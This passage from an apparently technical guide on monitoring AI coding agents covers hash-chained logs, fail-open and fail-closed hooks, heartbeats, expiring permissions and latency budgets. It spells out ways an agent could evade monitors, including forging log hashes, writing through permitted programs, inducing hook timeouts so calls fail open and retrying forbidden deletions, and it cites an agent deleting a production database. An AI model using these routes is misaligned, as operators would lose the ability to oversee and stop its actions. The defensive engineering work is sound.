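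An agent can use a permitted program to write to files it can't write to itself, as well as to read files it can't read itself. Suppose an updater runs under the monitor's account and installs whatever is on the repository's main branch each night. The agent can't write to the monitor's folder, but if it can get code onto that branch, the updater will install the code in that folder. The operator needs to list every program that can write to the monitor's files and check who controls what each one reads.

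### A small hash chain

An agent that can't change the monitor's rules may still be able to change the record of what it did. A *tamper-evident log* makes such changes visible by giving each entry a hash that depends on the entry and on the hash before it. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) gives the usual formula:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which it is infeasible to find two records with the same hash. A simpler toy version triples the previous hash, adds the volume number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The chain below starts from 10.

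| Entry | Original log | Hash | Forged log | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read volume 12 | 42 | Read volume 12 | 42 |
| 2 | Delete volume 40 | 66 | Delete volume 41 | 67 |
| 3 | Read volume 15 | 13 | Read volume 15 | 16 |

Suppose volume 40 held the live database and volume 41 held an old test copy. If the agent changes only the volume number in entry 2, the stored hash, 66, no longer matches. But if it also recomputes the hashes of entries 2 and 3, the forged log is consistent. An auditor can then detect the forgery only with a copy of the original final hash, 13, stored where the agent can't change it.

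*aiAuthZ* (2026) makes the latest hash available so operators can store it in an outside system that doesn't allow changes. The agent could still rewrite or remove entries added since the last hash was stored. Sending each entry to another machine as soon as the monitor writes it leaves the agent much less to rewrite, provided the login used for sending can't delete anything.

None of this stops an action. A flawless log at PocketOS would have accurately recorded the deletion of the database but would not have prevented it.

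### Actions missing from the log

Like the AEGIS log, a hash chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a harness writes a false record. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model did not produce. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

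Records can be incomplete even without tampering. The research harness SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason and a similar one, its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

Dai and colleagues' remedy was a second record, written outside the harness. A proxy logged all traffic between the harness and the model, and another component logged which processes ran and which files changed. The harness had no login for this second record and could reach the network only through the proxy. The harness had omitted anything that appeared only in the second record, and had probably invented anything that appeared only in its own.

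In a test with comparison rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. When language models had only the harness's record of an earlier set of runs, one detected 49 per cent of the alterations. Another detected 85 per cent but also misclassified 42 per cent of the genuine records as altered.

The second record also has gaps. If the harness changes the output of the last command, which never goes back to the model, the second record contains only a code for whether the command succeeded. The tasks lasted no more than seven minutes, so the results may not hold for an agent that works all day.

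For the running example, the hosting provider's list of requests could serve as the second record. A deletion that appears there but not in the monitor's log means that a request bypassed the monitor or that the log lost an entry. Zhao describes a similar case, in which a signed log lists three emails but the mail gateway delivered four, and warns that a person using the same account might have sent the fourth. The company can avoid that doubt by giving the proxy a token that nobody else uses. Even if the records match, the comparison would cover only requests to that provider.

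### Rules that go stale

Locked rules may keep blocking legitimate work after a project has changed, and a frustrated developer may then switch the monitor off.

Roy's list of forbidden commands quickly needed attention, growing from 14 rules to 586 through four revisions in five weeks. Of the 64 commands the harness refused over seven weeks, 54 were chains of several commands in which only one broke a rule. In a typical case, the command to delete the old build folder broke a rule, so the harness also refused the rebuild that followed. But none of the 64 refusals blocked ordinary work on the protected files, and Roy kept the rules.

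Suppliers have loosened controls for similar reasons. Originally, a person had to approve Copilot's changes before they could trigger a repository's automated jobs. GitHub made this approval optional because it slowed developers down, while acknowledging that the jobs may have access to secrets (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). This is indirect evidence, and nobody appears to have measured how often developers disable an agent's monitor because its rules are out of date.

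Approved changes to the monitor's rules should be quick to make, but the agent shouldn't be able to make them. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) has a second model approve low-risk requests and uses its logs to find rules that need adjusting, but users can't override the limits that administrators set. A smaller company could let the agent draft an exception and have a developer approve it from another device. If the exception covers one test volume and expires after a day, the developer can continue working and the old rule returns automatically.

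## Choosing what happens when the monitor fails

A monitor whose rules are protected can still crash or lose its connection in the middle of a task. The agent then either carries on unchecked (fail-open) or has to wait (fail-closed). If the operator hasn't chosen, the product's default applies, and in several major coding agents a failed hook lets the action through.

### Five failures in four placements

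Monitors fail in five main ways:

- In a crash, the monitor's program ends.
- In a hang, the program keeps running but never replies.
- In an overload, the monitor works but receives more actions than it can check in time.
- With a lost connection, the monitor works but the agent's machine can't reach it.
- With a wrong answer, the monitor replies promptly but approves a harmful action or refuses a harmless one.

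Fail-open and fail-closed settings don't apply when the monitor gives a wrong answer, because a wrong answer doesn't look like a failure. Wherever the monitor runs, the agent continues after a wrong approval unless another check catches the action.

In the other four cases, the action has no verdict. Whether the agent continues then depends largely on whether the action needs something only the monitor can supply. If a proxy holds the only production token and crashes, the agent can't delete the database, because nothing else can add the token to the request. A hook supplies only a verdict, so the harness needs a rule for what to do without one. A monitor that only watches, like the Copilot card that read its host's memory, cannot hold the agent back.

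The table shows what the agent does if the operator has added no special rule.

| Failure | Guard in the harness | Separate process or proxy | Monitor on the host | Separate hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Stops if the whole harness crashes, continues if the harness catches the error | Usually continues after a failed hook, stops at a proxy that is the only way out | Stops at the channels the monitor controls, continues inside the virtual machine | Stops at a network card that must forward its traffic, continues if the hardware only watches |
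| Hang | Waits, up to any time limit | Waits up to the time limit, then as for a crash | As for a crash | As for a crash |
| Overload | Slows down with the guard | Waits in a queue, then as for a hang | Waits at the monitored channels | Slows down at a network card, continues if the hardware only watches |
| Lost connection | Unaffected, unless the guard consults a server | As for a crash | Seldom arises on one machine | As for a crash |

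If a monitor failure blocks only one channel, the agent can still act through the others. For example, when the proxy is down, the coding agent can't reach the hosting provider, but it can still delete files in the project folder.

### When one crash stops both

A good argument for keeping the guard in the harness's process is that if a memory error ends the process, both stop and the agent can't propose another command. Engineers call this *shared fate*. A separate monitor can crash while the harness keeps running, and whether the agent then stops depends on a time limit, a setting and error-handling code that developers may never have tested.

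But the argument covers only failures that end the whole process. Developers often wrap plug-ins in an error handler so that a bug in one doesn't end the session. If the guard raises an error and the handler only logs it, the harness still runs the command.

A guard may also run in its own *thread*, one of several sequences of instructions that a process can run at once. In Python, an unhandled error in a thread normally ends that thread but not the program. Suppose the harness queues each action for the guard's thread to check. When the thread dies, the agent waits forever if the harness needs a reply and continues unmonitored if it doesn't. The agent may also run unmonitored after a crash if a service manager restarts the harness and the guard fails to load.

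Two libraries for Claude Code let a developer register a *callback*, a function in the developer's own program that runs before a tool call, but they handle timeouts in opposite ways. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a callback that exceeds its time limit blocks the call, according to the company's *Hooks reference*. The third-party library *claude-cli-sdk 0.5.1*, which has a default limit of 30 seconds, logs a warning and allows the call. According to its documentation, this is because a misbehaving callback should never block a session permanently.

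An operator who wants shared fate therefore has to make the harness exit whenever the guard raises an error or its thread stops.

### How host, network and virtual-machine monitors fail

Garfinkel and Rosenblum compared these failures in 2003 as part of their case for Livewire. A monitor that runs as an ordinary program on the host generally fails open, because the operating system has to keep running to restart it. They allowed an exception for a monitor that watches a single application, since it may be possible to suspend that application until the monitor is back.

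A coding agent can fit this exception. Linux can freeze every process in a container, and OpenShell's small helper already freezes the agent when it loses contact with its supervisor. Freezing also stops scripts the agent has started, if they run in the same container.

A monitor in the kernel often fails open too, according to Garfinkel and Rosenblum. Because it shares a failure domain with the rest of the kernel, a serious fault may also crash the machine or let an attacker take over the kernel.

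Network monitors fail open when they crash or when heavy traffic overwhelms them. Failing closed is often impractical because it would cut off every machine that shares the connection. Similarly, a crash in a fail-closed proxy stops every agent that uses it, whether that is one agent or 500. A company that wants to fail closed can limit the disruption by running several proxies.

If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the hypervisor can pause the guest while the monitor restarts. Livewire paused the guest at a forbidden write, so a monitor crash at that moment would have left the guest stopped. But four of Livewire's six checks ran at intervals, and after a crash between checks, the guest would have kept running until something detected the failure. Pausing the guest also can't stop a deployment job the agent has already started on another machine.

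### Denying by default and blocking on a crash

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended *fail-safe defaults*, a principle they traced to E. Glaser in 1965. A protection system should list what it permits and refuse everything else. If the designer forgets to list a legitimate action, the system refuses it and somebody soon complains, whereas an action missing from a list of forbidden ones is allowed, and nobody may notice in normal use.

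The principle concerns requests the designer didn't foresee, although its name suggests a rule about crashes. For example, the coding agent might ask to shrink a storage volume, which would destroy data, and the rules might not cover shrinking because nobody thought of it. An operator has to decide separately what happens when the monitor isn't working.

| The rules list | The monitor is working | The monitor is down, fail-closed | The monitor is down, fail-open |
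|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Refuses to shrink the volume | Nothing happens | The volume shrinks |
| Forbidden actions | The volume shrinks | Nothing happens | The volume shrinks |

If the monitor fails open, even a strict list therefore gives no protection during an outage. A monitor that fails closed can still have gaps in the rules it applies while running.

Saltzer and Schroeder also extended complete mediation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which are easy to miss. Claude Code, for example, can run a hook by calling a tool on a tool server, but such hooks don't run when a session starts because the servers aren't available yet. If a monitor takes ten seconds to restart, the agent should wait until it is running before starting, and should stop before an administrator takes the monitor down for an update.

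### What products do by default

Infrastructure software often fails closed. Envoy, a widely used proxy, can ask a separate authorization service about each request. If the service returns an error or can't be reached, Envoy refuses the request unless the operator has enabled `failure_mode_allow`.

Kubernetes can consult a separate service, called an *admission webhook*, before it accepts a change to a cluster. By default, the current version of the interface rejects the change if the webhook fails or takes longer than 10 seconds, while the earlier beta version ignored such failures. The stricter default can cause a deadlock if the webhook runs in the cluster it guards and all its containers crash, because Kubernetes may need the webhook's approval to create their replacements. Operators usually avoid this by exempting the webhook's own part of the cluster from the check, but then the agent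 must not have permission to change that part.

Hooks in coding agents mostly do the opposite and let the call through when they fail. In Claude Code, a hook script reports its result with an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. A code of 2 blocks the tool call. Any other nonzero code lets the call continue unless the script also printed a valid denial. The usual code for failure on Unix systems is 1, so a crashed script usually lets the call through. The call also continues if a script can't start, a server can't be reached, or a hook exceeds its time limit, which is 10 minutes by default for scripts.

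If the monitor fails, the call still goes through Claude Code's ordinary permission rules rather than being approved automatically. Those rules may still require the developer's approval. In the mode that skips approval, there may be nothing left to stop the call.

Since version 2.1.295, an operator can add `onFailure: "block"` to a hook that runs a script or contacts a web server. Any of the failures above then blocks the tool call. The setting has no effect on hooks that run in the background, because the tool call doesn't wait for them.

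Details unrelated to policy can determine whether a failed hook blocks a call. If a hook's script is missing, the call proceeds when the hook starts the script with Node.js but stops when it uses Python, because Python exits with code 2 when it can't find a script. On Windows without Git Bash, some failed hooks also block calls that would proceed on other machines. An operator who tested one of these cases could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

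OpenAI's *Hooks* documentation from May 2026 describes a similar approach in Codex. If a hook replies with an unsupported field, Codex treats the hook as failed, reports the error and continues the tool call. Codex doesn't support the reply "ask", which in Claude Code means that a person should decide, so a hook copied from Claude Code could request approval and the tool call would run without it. *Codex CLI Hooks* (2026), an independent guide, lists fail-open among the hook system's design principles.

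Codex also skips any hook with a new or changed definition until the user reviews it, unless an administrator manages the hook. This protects developers from malicious hooks in a downloaded project. But if a company distributes a new version of its monitor as an ordinary hook, developers may have no monitor until they approve the new version.

| Product | What happens if the check fails | How to change it |
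|---|---|---|
| Envoy, external authorization | Refuses the request | Turn on `failure_mode_allow` |
| Kubernetes admission webhook | Rejects the change | Set `failurePolicy` to `Ignore` |
| Claude Code, script or web hook | Continues to the ordinary permission rules | Set `onFailure` to `"block"` |
| Codex hook, unsupported reply | Reports the error and continues | Return only supported fields |
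| Gemini CLI, exit code other than 0 or 2 | Warns and continues | Make the script return 2 when it detects a fault |
| Mistral's Vibe | Warns | Set `strict` to `true` |

The Gemini CLI entry draws on two Google documents, *Hooks reference* and *Gemini CLI hooks*. The second adds that the action goes ahead with its original parameters. Returning 2 doesn't help when the script file is missing, because the script never starts. Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, has a cleaner option, a strict mode that denies a tool call if the hook that runs before it fails.

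A configuration mistake can also prevent a monitor from running. When GitHub's Copilot loads hooks from a folder, it drops malformed entries and keeps the valid ones. If the hooks are in its settings file instead, GitHub's *hooks reference* warns that one invalid entry makes Copilot reject them all.

Such failures can last a long time. Aident's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127* recounts a bug report in which a project's folder name contained a space and the hook configuration lacked quotation marks. Eleven hooks failed to start 6,865 times in one session, and the tool calls went ahead each time. Claude Code's menu still listed the hooks, and the scripts worked when someone ran them by hand. This is one case from a company blog, but it fits Saltzer and Schroeder's point that people are slow to notice a failure that lets actions through.

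Claude Code and Codex CLI also have language-model reviewers, which blocked the action in all 10 failure combinations in the *Ring-0 by Default* tests. One product can contain both a check that fails closed and another that fails open, so an operator has to look up how each check fails.

### A check that gives up

EvoTrias, the system in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, uses hooks to stop agents from reading the code that scores their work. Its rules are strict, but it can fail open. When an agent tries to use a tool, a short-lived process must get a lock shared with the other agents in the run before it applies the rules. The lock prevents two agents from changing the task list at once. If the process times out, it logs the timeout and abandons the check, so none of the rules runs.

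The paper doesn't specify what happens to the tool call, but the behavior of Claude Code, one of the two coding agents that EvoTrias supports, largely determines it. An abandoned check produces no denial. When a hook ends without a verdict, Claude Code applies its ordinary permission rules, as it does by default when a hook fails. The tool call therefore goes ahead unless those rules stop it or the hook process exits with code 2.

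Even `onFailure: "block"` may not help. If the hook program logs the timeout and then exits normally, Claude Code detects no failure. The hook program should return an explicit denial when it cannot complete a permission check.

EvoTrias treats errors in single rules the same way. When a rule raises an error, EvoTrias logs it, skips the rule and runs the others, so that one faulty rule can't disable the whole layer. That is sensible for rules that only track tasks. But one of its security rules denies every shell command outside a short list, and if that rule fails, commands outside the list go to Claude Code's own permission rules instead, as they do during an outage.

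The consequences may be small in EvoTrias itself, which also keeps the scoring code in an isolated service where a benchmark allows. This protects the code even if the hooks don't run. Timeouts are probably more likely when more agents work at once, because each tool call waits longer for the lock.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Failing closed can also be a disaster. CrowdStrike sells a security monitor for company computers, and on Windows part of it ran in the kernel, where it could observe every program and resist tampering. On 19 July 2024 the company distributed a new file of detection rules. The file made the monitor look for a 21st input when the software supplied only 20, so the monitor read past the end of its data. Because this code ran in the kernel, the error crashed Windows instead of ending only the monitor, as it would have in an ordinary program.

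Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, and airlines, hospitals and banks had to suspend services. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they started, because the monitor loaded early and read the same file. Staff often had to repair them one by one. No attacker was involved, and the update changed the monitor's rules but not its program code.

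The outage is an extreme case of shared fate, in which the affected machines stopped along with their monitors, so none ran unmonitored. It also shows why a fail-closed monitor needs a recovery route that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as a way to start the machine with the last working version.

Microsoft responded by starting to move security software out of the kernel. In June 2025 it announced a platform that lets security products run as ordinary programs, with a private preview for selected security companies the following month. The announcement did not ban kernel drivers. Microsoft also required companies in its security partner programme to release updates gradually, watch for problems during each release, and rehearse their response to incidents. A separate Windows feature can download a repair for machines that repeatedly fail to start.

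If an agent's monitor runs outside the kernel, a faulty rule file crashes only the monitor instead of the whole machine, which keeps running without it. The operator still has to decide whether the agent may keep running too. Releasing updates gradually helps whether the monitor is inside or outside the kernel, because a bad update reaches only a few machines first.

### What 99.9 per cent availability allows

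A monitor that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for 8.76 hours a year. During those hours, the agents stop if the monitor fails closed and run unmonitored if it fails open. A monitor that needs three separate services, each available 99.9 per cent of the time, is down for about 26 hours a year if their failures don't overlap much.

When outages are random, failing open seems to add few losses. In the earlier example, an independent monitor left 10 losses per million tasks, and letting everything through 0.1 per cent of the time raises that only to 11.

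But an adversary who can cause an outage can also choose when it happens. If every harmful attempt comes while the monitor is down, losses rise to 1,000 per million tasks, the same as with no monitor. Causing an outage may not take much skill. Some text-matching rules take exponentially longer on carefully chosen input, so an adversary could plant an instruction that gets the agent to add such text to a command. If the hook then exceeds its time limit and fails open, the command runs.

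An agent with no hostile intent can have the same effect by retrying. Suppose the monitor fails at random on one in 1,000 checks and lets those actions through. An agent that keeps retrying a forbidden deletion has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. Stopping the agent after a few refusals prevents this.

If the monitor fails closed, an attacker who can crash it can halt all the company's agents. Saltzer and Schroeder counted denying people the use of their own system as a security violation, alongside unauthorized reading and changing of information. For most companies, though, a day without coding agents does less damage than losing a database.

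A simple comparison helps with a particular action. Let *a* be the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *d* the cost of making it wait. Going ahead without a monitor costs less than waiting only if

a × L < d

If *a* is 0.001 and the database is worth $200,000, deleting a volume without a check has an expected cost of $200. Waiting an hour might cost $50, so the deletion should wait. Reformatting a file that the developer could restore for $20 has an expected cost of two cents and can go ahead. If the agent or an attacker caused the outage, *a* may be close to 1 for the agent's next actions, and even small losses justify waiting.

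### A rule for each type of action

One setting for the whole agent is therefore too coarse. The rule below treats four types of action differently.

| Type of action | Example | While the monitor is down |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Opening a source file | Continue for a limited time, and keep a record for later review |
| Reversible write | Editing code in the project folder | Continue for a limited time, if a recent copy exists where the agent can't change it |
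| Irreversible act | Deleting a production volume, sending an email | Block until the monitor returns or a person approves through another route |
| Operation unsafe to interrupt | Migrating a database | Don't start one, but let one that has started reach its next safe stopping point |

Some reads should be grouped with the irreversible acts, because reading a password can't be undone and a web request can leak data. Reads of ordinary project files are safe to continue only if the agent can't send their contents anywhere new during the outage.

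For an operation that is unsafe to interrupt, the monitor should check the whole plan before the operation starts. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar dilemma in withdrawing someone's access to a file in use. Letting the person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may cause severe disruption. Dividing a migration into steps that each leave the database usable makes it easier to choose between stopping and continuing when the monitor fails, because the agent never has to continue for long without one.

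Something other than the failed monitor has to apply these rules. The agent shouldn't classify its own actions, since it could label a deletion as a reversible write. Shell commands are also hard to classify. The operator can enforce most of the rules with permissions that hold whether or not the monitor is running: an account that can write only to the project folder, network access that is blocked by default, and no production token on the agent's machine. Any action that doesn't clearly fit a permitted type should wait.

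### Heartbeats and expiring permissions

The rules above also depend on something detecting that the monitor has failed. A *heartbeat* is a message that a component sends at regular intervals to show it is working. Suppose the monitor sends one every 5 seconds, and a small program on the host freezes the agent after 15 seconds without one. The agent then stops 10 to 15 seconds after the monitor does, which is longer than the nine seconds the PocketOS deletion took.

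A heartbeat can also continue after the useful part of a program has failed. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety*, give an example from self-driving cars. A timer in the driving computer may keep producing the heartbeat after much of the driving software has crashed or started giving wrong results. The safety system detects a regular signal and treats the driving software as healthy.

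That example concerns the component that drives, but an agent's monitor can have the same fault. If one thread sends the heartbeat and another checks actions, the checking thread can die while the heartbeat continues. It is better to make the heartbeat depend on the checking itself. Every few seconds, the program on the host could send the monitor two test requests, one that it must refuse and one that it must allow, and count the heartbeat only if both answers are right. Neither request should have any effect if it gets through. This test catches a dead thread and a monitor that approves everything, but not one that misjudges only unusual commands.

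The agent must also be unable to forge the heartbeat. The monitor can include a new random number from each request in its reply and sign the reply with a key that the agent can't read, as in attestation.

An *expiring permission* stops the agent without anyone having to notice that the monitor has failed. The monitor gives the agent a credential that lasts 60 seconds and renews it every 20 seconds while all is well. If the monitor crashes, renewals stop and the credential expires 40 to 60 seconds later, which stops the agent. A half-minute outage doesn't interrupt it. The service that accepts the credential has to check the expiry time against its own clock, because the agent may be able to change the clock on its machine.

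A general permission that expires sooner leaves the agent less time to act unmonitored, but makes brief monitor faults more disruptive. No practical time limit is short enough to rule out a deletion that takes one request. For an irreversible action, the monitor should instead issue a permission that works once, names the exact action and volume, and expires within seconds. If the monitor is down, the agent cannot get this permission. If the monitor crashes just after issuing one, the agent can still carry out the deletion the monitor approved, but no other deletion.

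## Budgeting for delay

When a monitor checks an action before it happens, the agent has to wait for the verdict. That delay has three parts:

- *Reach time* is how long the request takes to get to the monitor and the verdict takes to come back.
- *Decision time* is how long the monitor takes to judge the request.
- *Waiting time* is whatever retries, queues and people add.

Where the monitor runs mainly affects how long it takes to reach it. If a language model takes 3 seconds to judge a command, moving it to another machine with a network round trip of one millisecond makes the check take 3.001 seconds.

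### Reaching the monitor

*Adapting the Actor Model of Concurrency for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) timed a message and its reply between two parts of one C++ program. The round trip took about 30 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) with direct function calls, 370 between two threads that constantly checked for messages, and about 3,300 between threads that slept until a message arrived. A guard in its own thread can therefore take 100 times as long to reach as one the harness calls directly, though neither delay is noticeable.

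*Performance Evaluation of Brokerless Messaging Libraries* (La Corte, Rashid and Dan, 2025) measured the delay between separate processes by sending 5,000 messages, one per millisecond, on an eight-core Intel machine. A one-kilobyte message arrived in under 20 microseconds (millionths of a second), and a 512-kilobyte message took more than 400. A harness that sends the monitor the whole conversation with each command therefore adds more delay than one that sends only the command.

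*SysComb* (2026) timed a million calls to getpid, a system call that does almost nothing, on an AMD processor running Linux 6.8. A call took 166 nanoseconds without a monitor, 201 with a wrapper library inside the process and 217 with a filter in the kernel. When a separate monitoring program handled the call, it took between 2,700 and 12,000 nanoseconds. The paper warns that programs can easily bypass the wrapper, so choosing it over the kernel filter saves 16 nanoseconds per call but provides much weaker protection.

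A monitor adds a little more delay when its rules need richer information. In *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), a file call took 1,318 nanoseconds without monitoring. A kernel monitor added 71 nanoseconds when its rule checked only a number, and about 240 when it also had to work out the file's path.

Proxies are slower because they have to parse each request. In *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF*, Brandner, Panda and colleagues (2026) ran a test application made of many small services at 1,500 requests a second. The Envoy proxy added 3.4 milliseconds to each request, more than half of it from parsing. But each request to this application sets off several more between its services, all of which pass through the proxy. An agent's request usually passes through a proxy only once, so their two-service test is a closer match. With the most complex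 rules in that test, Envoy added 0.78 milliseconds and a version in the kernel added 0.30. *TraDE* (2024) quotes a lower figure of about 0.25 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, for a pair of Envoy proxies handling one-kilobyte requests at 1,000 a second.

*Kairos* measured the delay added by a monitor with a microVM boundary. Each test cycle created, wrote, flushed to disk, read and deleted a four-kilobyte file. The test ran 200 cycles and was repeated three times. The monitor added 9.62 milliseconds per cycle, or about 1.9 per file operation. Its proxy added an average of 1.15 milliseconds per request across 50 permitted network requests. The 1.9-millisecond figure averages five different operations, so an agent that mostly reads files may see a smaller delay.

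Crossing into another virtual machine can take much less time than Kairos's 1.9 milliseconds. In *Secure IVSHMEM* (2025), two virtual machines on one laptop processor exchanged a number through shared memory in 8.4 microseconds. Most of Kairos's delay therefore probably comes from its file-system software, which a different design might speed up.

The table uses these measurements to show what 5,000 checks would add, leaving out decision time except in the last row.

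| Route to the monitor | Added delay per check | Added delay for 5,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Function call | 0.03 microseconds | 0.15 milliseconds |
| Filter in the kernel | 0.05 microseconds | 0.25 milliseconds |
| System call handed to another process | 2.5–12 microseconds | 12–60 milliseconds |
| Short message to another process and back | Under 40 microseconds | Under 0.2 seconds |
| Proxy with complex rules | 0.78 milliseconds | 3.9 seconds |
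| Kairos's file channel | 1.9 milliseconds | 9.5 seconds |
| Any route, with a model that takes 3 seconds to decide | 3 seconds | 4 hours 10 minutes |

### Deciding

Applying even a simple rule usually takes longer than calling the monitor. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) ran checks inside an agent's program 10,000 times each. The checks took 109 to 256 microseconds on average, compared with 12 microseconds for a call with no check. One of the slower checks spent most of its time matching text patterns.

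A small trained classifier takes longer but can run on an ordinary processor. The one in *AgentRedBench* (2026) scanned each tool's output for injected instructions in a median of 39 milliseconds on a single core.

Language models are slower still, and their speed depends on the model, the hardware and the length of the output. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compared two reviewers on the same GPU over 277 agent steps. One returned only "safe" or "unsafe" and took 0.15 seconds per step. The other also gave a reason and, when necessary, a question for the user, and took 1.57 seconds. The agent's model took 3.75 seconds per step. In *StepGuard* (2026), a reviewer took 0.6 seconds per call and accounted for 7 per cent of total task time. AgentBouncer's model took 3.3 seconds per decision, according to Joos and Pradel.

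The easiest way to reduce decision time is to call the judging model less often. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a model that judged every action added 2.4 seconds to an average task of two actions. When fixed checks settled most cases and the model judged only 3.1 per cent of them, the average added delay fell to 0.073 seconds. In *ToolFence* (2026), fixed checks likewise approve expected calls without a model. Across 200 AgentDojo cases, the average task took 10.3 seconds, compared with 6.3 undefended and 81.7 under CaMeL.

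### Retries and people

A refusal can take more time than an approval because the agent has to make a new plan. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tested a guard that returns the reason for its objection and prompts the agent for a new plan. The average time per step rose from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds. The longest added delay was 24 seconds, and such delays usually occurred when the context was long and the agent had used up all its attempts.

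Delays in everyday use are very uneven. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. For Codex, the researchers could measure the time around a tool's run, such as approvals and start-up, separately from the run itself. The median was 0.13 seconds, but for one call in a hundred this surrounding time was 10 seconds or more, which the researchers suspect was due to approvals. Over 200 calls, using the median gives a total of 26 seconds, while using the mean of 1.11 seconds gives 222. An operator should therefore budget with the mean and look at the slowest calls separately.

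People are the slowest part. In the same sessions, the median gap before a developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, and one gap in ten exceeded 20 minutes. These gaps include reading and thinking time, so they are only a rough guide to how fast someone would approve a command. At that pace, a task that needed 20 approvals would probably include two waits of more than 20 minutes.

### A budget for one task

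Suppose the coding agent's repair involves 5,000 file operations, 200 network requests and 200 tool calls. The company runs the agent behind a boundary like Kairos's and has a language model review every tool call, at an assumed 3 seconds each.

| Check | Calculation | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| File operations at the boundary | 5,000 × 1.9 milliseconds | 9.5 seconds |
| Network requests at the boundary | 200 × 1.2 milliseconds | 0.24 seconds |
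| Model review of tool calls | 200 × 3 seconds | 600 seconds |

The boundary accounts for under 2 per cent of the added time. Moving the monitor into the harness would save at most 10 seconds but lose the protection that the virtual machine provides.

A session of 200 tool calls is long but not extreme. Zhu and colleagues found an average of 101 per session, and one session in ten had more than 176. At their average model and tool speeds, the task would take about 80 minutes unmonitored. The boundary would add 0.2 per cent to that time and the reviewer would add 13 per cent. If every step instead took the median time of about 5 seconds, the task would take 14 minutes and the reviewer would add about 70 per cent.

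### When low-level events dominate

The conclusion reverses if there are enough fast events or few enough slow checks. At 1.9 milliseconds each, about 316,000 file operations would take as long as the 600 seconds of review. If fixed rules settled all but 3.1 per cent of the tool calls, as in *Agent-Sentry*, review would take only 19 seconds, and fewer than 10,000 file operations would take as long. A company that has already made its reviewer efficient should therefore look next at the delay the boundary adds.

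Joos and Pradel's tasks took about a minute without a monitor, and AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions per task. If each decision had concerned a file operation sent through Kairos's file channel, the boundary would have added 54 seconds, nearly doubling the task's length. That overstates the likely delay, since many of the decisions concerned system files that Kairos doesn't monitor.

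Joos and Pradel calculated that sending every one of those events to a model would take 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. Preset rules settled 96.7 per cent of the decisions, and reused verdicts settled nearly all the rest. The model judged about eight per task, which took 25 seconds. The average task still slowed from 60 to 108 seconds, and the model accounted for only roughly half of the added time. An operator therefore needs to time whole tasks as well as single checks.

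Placement matters most for a monitor that inspects every system call. A large build might make 10 million of them. Based on the *SysComb* figures, a kernel filter would add half a second to the build, while handing each call to another process would add between 25 seconds and 2 minutes. The tenfold gain that Sharif and colleagues measured for a monitor inside the virtual machine would also be worth having for this kind of work.

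### Checking before, checking afterwards and holding effects

An operator can also avoid delay by letting the agent continue while the monitor decides. The risk then depends on how much harm the agent can do in that time.

| Method | When the agent waits | Harm possible before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Check before the action | Every time | None from that action, though earlier commands may still be running |
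| Check after the action | Seldom, in principle | Everything the action can do, and everything the agent does next |
| Hold the effects while the agent continues | When it needs a real reply, or when the monitor must settle held effects first | None outside the boundary from held effects, but the agent may damage its own virtual machine or build on work that the monitor later discards |

When the monitor checks actions only after they run, harm grows with the agent's speed. A script that deletes ten files a second will have deleted 30 before a reviewer that takes 3 seconds can answer. If the monitor checks only every 30 seconds, as Copilot did, the script could delete 300 files between checks.

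Joos and Pradel measured the effect of delay with AgentSentinel, the monitor in their tests that judged events after they happened. In 24 of 340 attacks, AgentSentinel killed the process only after the attack had taken full effect. In another 37, the attack had a partial effect, such as a request that reached the attacker without some of the stolen data.

Killing a process can come too late to stop a system call, even when the monitor reacts as the call begins. *SysComb* explains that the kernel continues the call until it reaches a point where it can handle the kill signal. SysComb therefore makes the call return an error, which prevents the call's code from running at all.

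Later checks are not necessarily faster overall. AgentSentinel added about three and a half minutes per task, 4.5 times as much as AgentBouncer, because it consulted a model 64 times instead of 8.

Holding the agent's effects for review, as *Kairos* does, gives most of the protection of an earlier check and lets the agent keep working during part of the review. It works less well when later steps need the held result, as on AgentDyn. The reviewing model also increased token use by 18 per cent in ordinary runs and 34 per cent under attack.

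The rule for outages mostly applies to delays too. Reversible edits can go ahead and be checked later, but irreversible actions need a check first, unless the monitor can hold them, as it could hold an email that needs no immediate answer.

### Queues and the temptation to bypass

These figures mostly describe a monitor with one agent to serve. A reviewer that takes 3 seconds and handles one request at a time can judge 20 a minute. Suppose five agents share it and each sends a tool call every 20 seconds, for a total of 15 a minute. In the simplest queueing model, where both arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time for a verdict is

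review time ÷ (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)

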